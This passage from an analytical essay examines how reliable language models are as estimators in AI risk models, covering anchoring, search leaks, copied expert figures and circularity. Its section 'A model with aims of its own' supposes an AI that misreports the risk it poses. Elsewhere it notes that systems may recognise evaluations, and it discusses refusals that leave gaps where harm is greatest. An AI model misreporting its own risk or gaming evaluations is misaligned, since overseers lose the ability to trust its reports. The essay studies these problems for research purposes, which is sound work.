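A figure in the prompt is a legitimate input, but it can make a model's agreement with experts look more impressive than it is. The reworded ransom question gives a baseline of $550,000. GPT-5.1's first-round medians differed from the experts' by an average of 6% across the five capability levels, and Opus 4.1's differed by 19%. Answering $550,000 every time would have given an average difference of 9%.

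GPT-5.1's estimates could therefore be close to the experts' largely because both started from the same value. An analyst can test this by changing the baseline in the prompt. If lowering it to $400,000 also lowers the model's estimates by about a quarter, the model is using the figure it was given. If the estimates stay near $550,000, it is probably relying on something memorised.

### Leaks through web search

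Researchers who test forecasters on past events usually restrict web searches to pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on about 390 questions. The restricted searches still returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

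Some pages had changed since their publication date. One was a database of missile launches, first published in 2017, that included launches up to 2023. Another was a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. Dates on the pages could also be wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

On 93 questions from 2025, a language model had a Brier score of 0.108 when given pages that contained the answer or strong hints, and 0.242 when given pages without such leaks. It scored 0.244 with no pages, so the pages without leaks barely helped. A test with leaks could therefore make a model look skilled at forecasting when it had only looked up the outcome.

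Checking the content of each page removes most leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), 137 of 10,000 search results still contained a later fact after such a check. A language model labelled the results, and human reviewers confirmed all 137 leaks and found none in a sample of 1,000 others. If leaks were independent, a model that read 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one later fact, although many of these facts would be irrelevant to the question.

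AIRO's models cannot have seen the outcomes they forecast, because nobody knows yet whether a catastrophe will happen by 2050. But they can find other people's forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's project page mentions no limit on reading them. The models list their key sources, but these lists may omit pages a model read. A complete log of searches and pages would include them, though it still wouldn't show what the model learned in training.

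AIRO's models evidently do not just repeat the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's own expert panel, since their forecast for 2050 is three times as high. It is hard to tell where their figure does come from, because many others have been published. The institute mentions in its launch post that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. These forecasts concern different events and periods, so if a model blended them, the result would not be a valid forecast for any of the original questions.

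### When repetition matters

If an analyst only needs a value for a parameter, repetition may do no harm. A good expert estimate is still good when a language model repeats it. But the experts' report is a better source because it also gives the date, the range and the assumptions.

Repeating a published figure does harm when the copy is counted as a second piece of evidence. Suppose an analyst estimates from incident data that a step succeeds 20% of the time, and a published expert panel estimates 40%. Each estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent. Averaging them gives 30%, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The analyst then asks a language model for an estimate and gets 40% again.

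| Treatment of the model's answer | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the panel's estimate | 30% | 7.1 points |
| One new independent estimate | 33.3% | 5.8 points |
| Ten models, each counted as independent | 38.3% | 2.9 points |

If the models copied the panel's figures, the first row is correct no matter how many models the analyst asks. The other rows move the estimate towards the panel's and make it look more certain, although nobody has learned anything new about the attack.

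Partial copying is harder to detect. Let *h* be the experts' estimate, *x* the estimate that the model would have given without it, and *w* the weight that the model gives to the experts. The model's answer *m* then satisfies

*m − h = (1 − w)(x − h)*

With *w* at 0.5, a model whose own estimate would be 20% gives 30% when the experts' estimate is 40%. Its distance from the experts falls from 20 points to 10, though its own estimate is no better. A newer model could therefore match SaferAI's experts more closely than GPT-5.1 did simply because it had learned their answers.

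A copied estimate also doesn't change with new evidence, which removes one of the main reasons to use a panel that an analyst can rerun cheaply. And it can't be better than its source. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that published extinction probabilities mainly "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". If they are right, a language model that repeats those probabilities makes the same intuitions and fears look even more rigorous.

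### When models learn from other models

Some published estimates were themselves made by models. SaferAI released Claude's results for eight risk models that its human panel had not covered. There may be few other detailed published estimates for some of their parameters, so a later model trained on Claude's numbers could repeat them. An analyst who asked that model about state espionage might then take its agreement with Claude as independent confirmation. Claude's counts for ransomware were well below the human experts', and a similar error could pass from one generation of models to the next.

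AIRO's models could be influenced by their own earlier forecasts within weeks, because they search the web, where the institute publishes those forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives equal weight to last week's published figure and its own fresh assessment. Both are 4% until some event raises the assessment to 8%. The published figure then rises to 6%, 7% and 7.5% over the next three weeks, so a reader would see the risk keep growing even though the evidence had changed only once.

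News coverage creates further copies. Harford reports AIRO's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, while the institute's launch post gives 6%. The forecast may have changed between the two, but a later model could still learn both figures and treat them as separate forecasts. Harford says that AI systems produced the number, but someone who repeats it from his column may leave that out.

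### Keeping the tests clean

The best protection against models repeating published figures is to compare their estimates with those of a human panel whose answers nobody has published yet. Researchers could collect the models' estimates first and release the experts' estimates afterwards. Each released set of answers is a reliable test only for models that already exist, because later models may have seen them in training, and replacing the set is expensive. Releasing the answers for a few parameters at a time would keep a panel useful for longer.

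*Recall tests* take little effort, so an analyst can run them on every new model. The analyst should ask for the published figures by name, and also show part of the table as a cue. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the model has learned the figures, though a wrong answer would not rule this out. Comparing models with different training cutoffs also helps. If only the newer ones reproduce the experts' dip on Unbreakable, they may have learned it from the pilot study, or they may have become better at spotting a task that is merely tedious.

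For *web search*, El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies of the web with reliable dates. Even these can leak later information if a current search engine ranks the pages, because its ranking reflects what later turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got prominent results about American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only in January 2021. AIRO needs current news, so a frozen copy would not suit it. The institute could instead run each model with and without access to pages that contain risk forecasts. The difference would show how much those pages influence the answers, but not how much the models absorbed in training.

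Paleka and colleagues suggest another approach for questions that will have a known outcome. Researchers would give the system the human crowd's forecast and score only its improvement on that forecast, so copying would earn no credit. Most parameters in a risk model have no such outcome, but researchers could do this for yearly statistics such as reported cybercrime losses.

*Altered questions* have no published answers for a model to repeat. An analyst could change SaferAI's worksheet so that 10% of victims pay instead of 30%, or so that the criminals face an invented kind of defence. The analyst couldn't compare the estimates with a true answer, but could check whether they change sensibly and ask a few human experts the same questions.

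An artificial world can also supply true answers. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study forecasts about cause and effect. They can replay a game many times from the same point with one thing changed and observe the range of outcomes. The result of a game that nobody has played yet can't be in a model's training data, but predicting it well would be only weak evidence that the model understands ransomware groups.

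## Is it circular for AI systems to estimate the risk from AI?

Using AI systems to estimate the risk from AI can be circular, but an estimate isn't wrong just because an AI system produced it. The circularity is harmful when the estimator's errors are correlated with the risk, so that the most dangerous systems look safer than they are. Claude's ransomware estimates may already contain an error of this kind, though probably for mundane reasons.

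*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 workshop paper, uses the term "epistemic circularity" for the worry that the tools producing the estimates share architectures with the systems under assessment. The paper predicts that the resulting bias will grow as AI systems become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, and that it will matter most where there are few measurements to check against. It reports no experiment on the question, but its authors include Murray and other SaferAI researchers who use LLM estimators themselves.

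The fact that a language model shares an architecture with the systems it assesses is a weak objection on its own, since a steel ruler can measure steel. More specific problems could make its estimates unreliable. One model may be used for several tasks in the same study, models may misjudge what AI can do, training may push their answers in one direction, or a model may have aims of its own.

### One model in several roles

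In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how much AI would help attackers. The same model's Cybench results determined which capability level represented the best AI of October 2025. Claude had little opportunity to distort the result by overestimating its own ability, because Cybench records whether an agent actually solves each exercise. The prompts also described a hypothetical AI system, and SaferAI's researchers chose the current level from Anthropic's published results. They had to trust Anthropic to report its own model's results accurately. For BountyBench, they used an agent from OpenAI.

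The difficulty ranking of the BountyBench tasks is a bigger concern, because language models produced it and it helps to set the current level. OpenAI's agent solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, where 47 is the hardest. These ranks add up to 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

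A slightly different ranking would have changed the outcome. If the ranks of the five solved tasks had added up to 104, nine less than they did, the agent would have counted as solving only the first 13 tasks. Claude gave estimates for ten tasks, including task 14, and the next one below it is task 3, so "current AI" would have dropped from the third of ten levels to the second.

There is also little evidence that the ranking measures what is hard for an AI agent. OpenAI's agent solved two of the 14 tasks ranked easiest and three of the 19 ranked hardest. The average position of its solved tasks was 22.6, compared with an expected 24 for five tasks picked at random. Five tasks are too few to reject the ranking, but every estimate assumes that a system able to solve one task can solve all the easier ones.

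SaferAI's comparison with human experts cannot reveal such an error, because the experts and Claude worked from the same ranking. A cybersecurity expert checked part of the ranking. That check would catch a task that people find much harder than its position implies, but might miss one that is hard for people and easy for AI.

In *Scalable Delphi*, the overlap affects the analysis of the written rationales. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.5 to label the rationales from all the panels, including those from an older GPT model, GPT-5.1. On average, GPT-5.5 found 4.8 of the 11 kinds of argument in a GPT-5.1 rationale, compared with 2.8 for Opus 4.1 and 1.9 for the human experts. A judge model that detects arguments more easily in prose like its own would produce this order. But GPT-5.1's rationales were also the longest. Per 100 characters, GPT-5.5 found 0.65 kinds of argument for GPT-5.1, 0.68 for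 Opus 4.1 and 0.79 for the humans, so length alone could explain GPT-5.1's lead.

Lorenz and Fritz describe the judge's bias towards its own model family as small but not zero. The labelling cost about $12, so repeating it with another developer's model would be an affordable check. This bias cannot have changed the risk estimates, because the judge labelled the rationales after the panels had finished.

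Some models also had to predict their own results in the hidden-score test. Llama-4 Maverick was one of the ten BountyBench agents, and Opus 4.1 was one of the 20 on Cybench. This overlap is harmless because the true scores are known and any favouritism would count as an error. Researchers could even test for favouritism by comparing a model's error on its own score with other models' errors on that score.

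### Do models know what AI systems can do?

An estimator needs a realistic idea of what AI can do. Researchers can test part of this by asking a model whether it will succeed at a task before it tries. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) did this with 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its probability of success on a task and, in a separate step, attempted it. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which SaferAI and Lorenz and Fritz used as estimators. The researchers switched off extended reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before predicting its success.

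On average, every model overestimated its chance of solving a task. Most models' estimates still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve, meaning that a randomly chosen solved task had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one more than half the time. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

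A second experiment tested whether the models learn from experience. Barkan and colleagues offered each model 512 sequences of nine programming contracts. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. It could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it would complete successfully would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

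The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts rather than because they chose much better ones. All the models still expected to succeed more than half the time. Their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came from inaccurate probabilities.

In the third experiment, ten models worked through 500 larger software tasks and updated their estimates of their own success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The reasoning models' predictions were no better than those of the other models. An analyst therefore can't assume that a longer analysis of an attack will correct an inflated view of what AI can do.

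Small models can be much worse at predicting their own success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

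Errors of this size would matter in a risk model. Suppose an attack has three steps and an AI agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, so the whole attack works 12.5% of the time. An estimator that is 15 percentage points too high on every step would estimate 27%, and one that is 41 points too high would estimate 75%.

But the published risk estimates don't suggest that the estimator overrates AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities were close to those of SaferAI's human experts, and its estimates of counts were usually lower. One reason may be that the prompts supplied a baseline and stated which tasks the hypothetical system could solve, so Claude didn't have to estimate these itself. In the hidden-score test, where GPT-5.1 was given other agents' results, its average error was only about 5 points. Including measured results in the prompt seems to make up for many of the gaps in a model's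 knowledge of AI systems.

It may also help to ask the model how much effort a step would take, as well as how likely it is to succeed. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks and found that their reports of effort and ability predicted correct answers better than their stated confidence did. However, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a prediction task were comparatively unreliable when based on the task's description.

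Better self-knowledge would also make AI models riskier. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed action during a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an AI agent that can predict when it will fail is more useful to an attacker. The models that best estimate AI's abilities may therefore be among those that most need assessing.

### Does training tilt the answers?

Developers train their models to be helpful and to avoid causing harm. This training could lead a model to understate the danger of products like itself, or to overstate it because caution was rewarded. The workshop paper says that LLM estimates reflect the data and refinement that went into training, and are not free from "bias or potential manipulation".

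There is little direct evidence. The cleanest test would be to ask one model the same risk questions before and after safety training. Neither SaferAI nor Lorenz and Fritz did this. They used finished models, which differ between developers in data, size and general abilities as well as in safety training.

Comparisons between developers do not show a simple bias toward higher or lower risk estimates. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 gave a far higher estimate of the number of ransomware groups than OpenAI's GPT-5.1. But in AIRO's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest figure and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest. If Anthropic's training consistently raised its models' estimates of AI risk, Opus 5 should not have given the lowest figure. However, the two comparisons involve different models and questions, so a bias that varies by subject is still possible.

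The ice-sheet study is a useful comparison because AI developers have no obvious stake in estimates about ice sheets in 2300. There too, Opus 4.1's estimates rose more steeply than GPT-5.1's as the questions moved further from what people have observed. Opus 4.1's high ransomware counts may therefore reflect a general tendency to extrapolate steeply rather than anything specific to AI.

An analyst could test for bias more directly by changing who helps the criminals. In one prompt, they would have help from an AI system with certain abilities, and in another, from a team of human specialists with the same abilities, speed and cost. If the estimates differed, the analyst could ask whether the difference was justified.

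Refusals would cause a different problem. If a model answered questions about petty fraud but refused those about attacks on power grids, the missing answers would be concentrated where the harm is greatest. Five personas on the same model would be likely to refuse the same questions. *Scalable Delphi*, by Lorenz and Fritz, reports an estimate from every simulated panelist at every capability level for its ransom question, so refusals did not affect that question. But ransomware is a widely discussed crime, so this is weak evidence of how models would respond to questions about biological weapons.

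### A model with aims of its own

An AI system whose aims conflict with its developers' could have a reason to misreport the risk it poses, which would make its estimates least reliable when the risk is highest.

This limits what a reassuring answer can show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has such aims, in which case it always reports a low risk. Suppose also that a system without such aims reports a low risk 80% of the time. After a low report, the chance that the system has such aims is

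*0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%*

The low estimate has slightly raised the probability that the system has such aims, when it was supposed to rule them out. These numbers are invented, but a low estimate cannot lower that probability as long as a system with such aims is at least as likely to give one as a system without them.

The problem is most serious for risk models of how people could lose control of AI, because the system under assessment is the source of danger. In a model of ransomware risk, the danger comes from criminals who use AI, so an estimator has a less obvious reason to mislead people about it. The problem is also less serious if the estimator is a different system from the one under assessment, although two systems with similar training could share the same aims.

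### Human experts judge humans too

People routinely assess risks that people create. Criminologists study criminals, and nuclear safety analysts estimate how often human operators make mistakes. Few people would reject their work as circular. Being human may even help them understand how a tired operator or a greedy criminal behaves.

The comparison is partly fair, but those analysts don't usually assess themselves. An operator who rates his own reliability for a licence application does, and regulators would want someone else to check his answer. A panel of five personas on one model is more like five copies of that operator than five criminologists.

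The better reply is that dependence matters only if it produces errors that correlate with the risk. The table shows two invented estimators and four AI systems, with annual damage in millions of dollars.

| | True damage | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| System 2 | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| System 3 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| System 4 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

Estimator A is always wrong by half, but it ranks the systems correctly, and an analyst who learned the true damage from any one system could correct the estimates for the rest. Estimator B is nearly right about Systems 1 and 2, the two safest, but rates System 4, the most dangerous, below System 3. A test on only Systems 1 and 2 would make B look better, although B is the worse guide to System 4.

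Real estimates resemble both A's and B's. In the first round of the ransomware study, GPT-5.1's estimate of the total attempts per year by all groups was below the human experts' by a similar proportion at the lowest and highest capability levels. If the experts were right, this would be an error like A's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of total damage fell further below the experts' as the tasks became harder, which is closer to B's error. Opus 4.1's estimates moved in the opposite direction, from fewer attempts than the experts estimated at the lowest level to far more at the highest.

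Cautious extrapolation alone can make an estimator miss more of the damage as AI improves, even if the estimator has no hidden aims. Human experts can make the same mistake, and they serve here only as a reference. This pattern is why an analyst should look at how the errors change with the capability level, as well as their average size.

### What breaks the circle

*Measured outcomes* do this best, because they don't depend on what any estimator believes. But Murray and colleagues note that experiments comparing attackers with and without AI are expensive and sometimes impossible. Nobody can run a realistic trial of a leading state's hackers spying on a weapons manufacturer. These experiments also cover only existing AI systems, so an estimator like B could pass every test available today and fail on the next generation of systems.

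Benchmark scores are measurements too, but the system being assessed helps produce them. Workshop participants raised concerns that AI systems may recognise an evaluation and that developers may tune systems to do well on it. A score that is too low would place the system in the wrong row of the risk model's table, even if every estimate in the table were correct.

*Incident data* come from victims and investigators, so they are largely independent of the estimator, but it is hard to work out what AI contributed. According to the workshop paper, public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record the role of AI even when other sources confirm it, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. The paper also predicts that data on attacks without AI will become scarcer as criminals adopt AI. Analysts would then lack a current baseline, and might be able to measure uplift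 only in experiments with recruited participants.

Human review can catch errors when a specialist knows enough independently to recognise them. It works less well for estimates about future AI systems, because the reviewer may know no more about those systems than the model does. A reviewer who consults the same language model while checking its estimates also reintroduces its errors. The workshop paper recommends combining automated estimates with human oversight, partly because policymakers may distrust numbers from AI even where AI forecasts as well as people do. Human approval can make policymakers more willing to accept an estimate even when it doesn't improve the estimate's accuracy.

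Using models from other developers as estimators protects against a bias that only one company's training introduces, but much less against mistakes that models from different developers share.

*Older models* are an easy option that deserves more attention. A model that predates the system under assessment cannot be that system, and if it is less capable, it is also less likely to be able to mislead anyone. Its knowledge will be out of date, but the analyst can supply recent evidence in the prompt. The loss in judgment may be modest, since Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models, except for Claude, were generally no better at predicting their own success. But the model should still be stronger than Llama-4 Maverick or Qwen3.5-9B.

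An older open-weight model has a further advantage, because an analyst can keep an unchanged copy for years. If its estimates rise, the cause must be the evidence, the prompt or chance, since the model is the same. The analyst could also ask the old model and the newest one the same questions, some about AI and some about other subjects, such as ice sheets. If the new model gave lower estimates only for AI, the analyst would need to find out whether it had information the old model lacked or whether its training had biased its answers.
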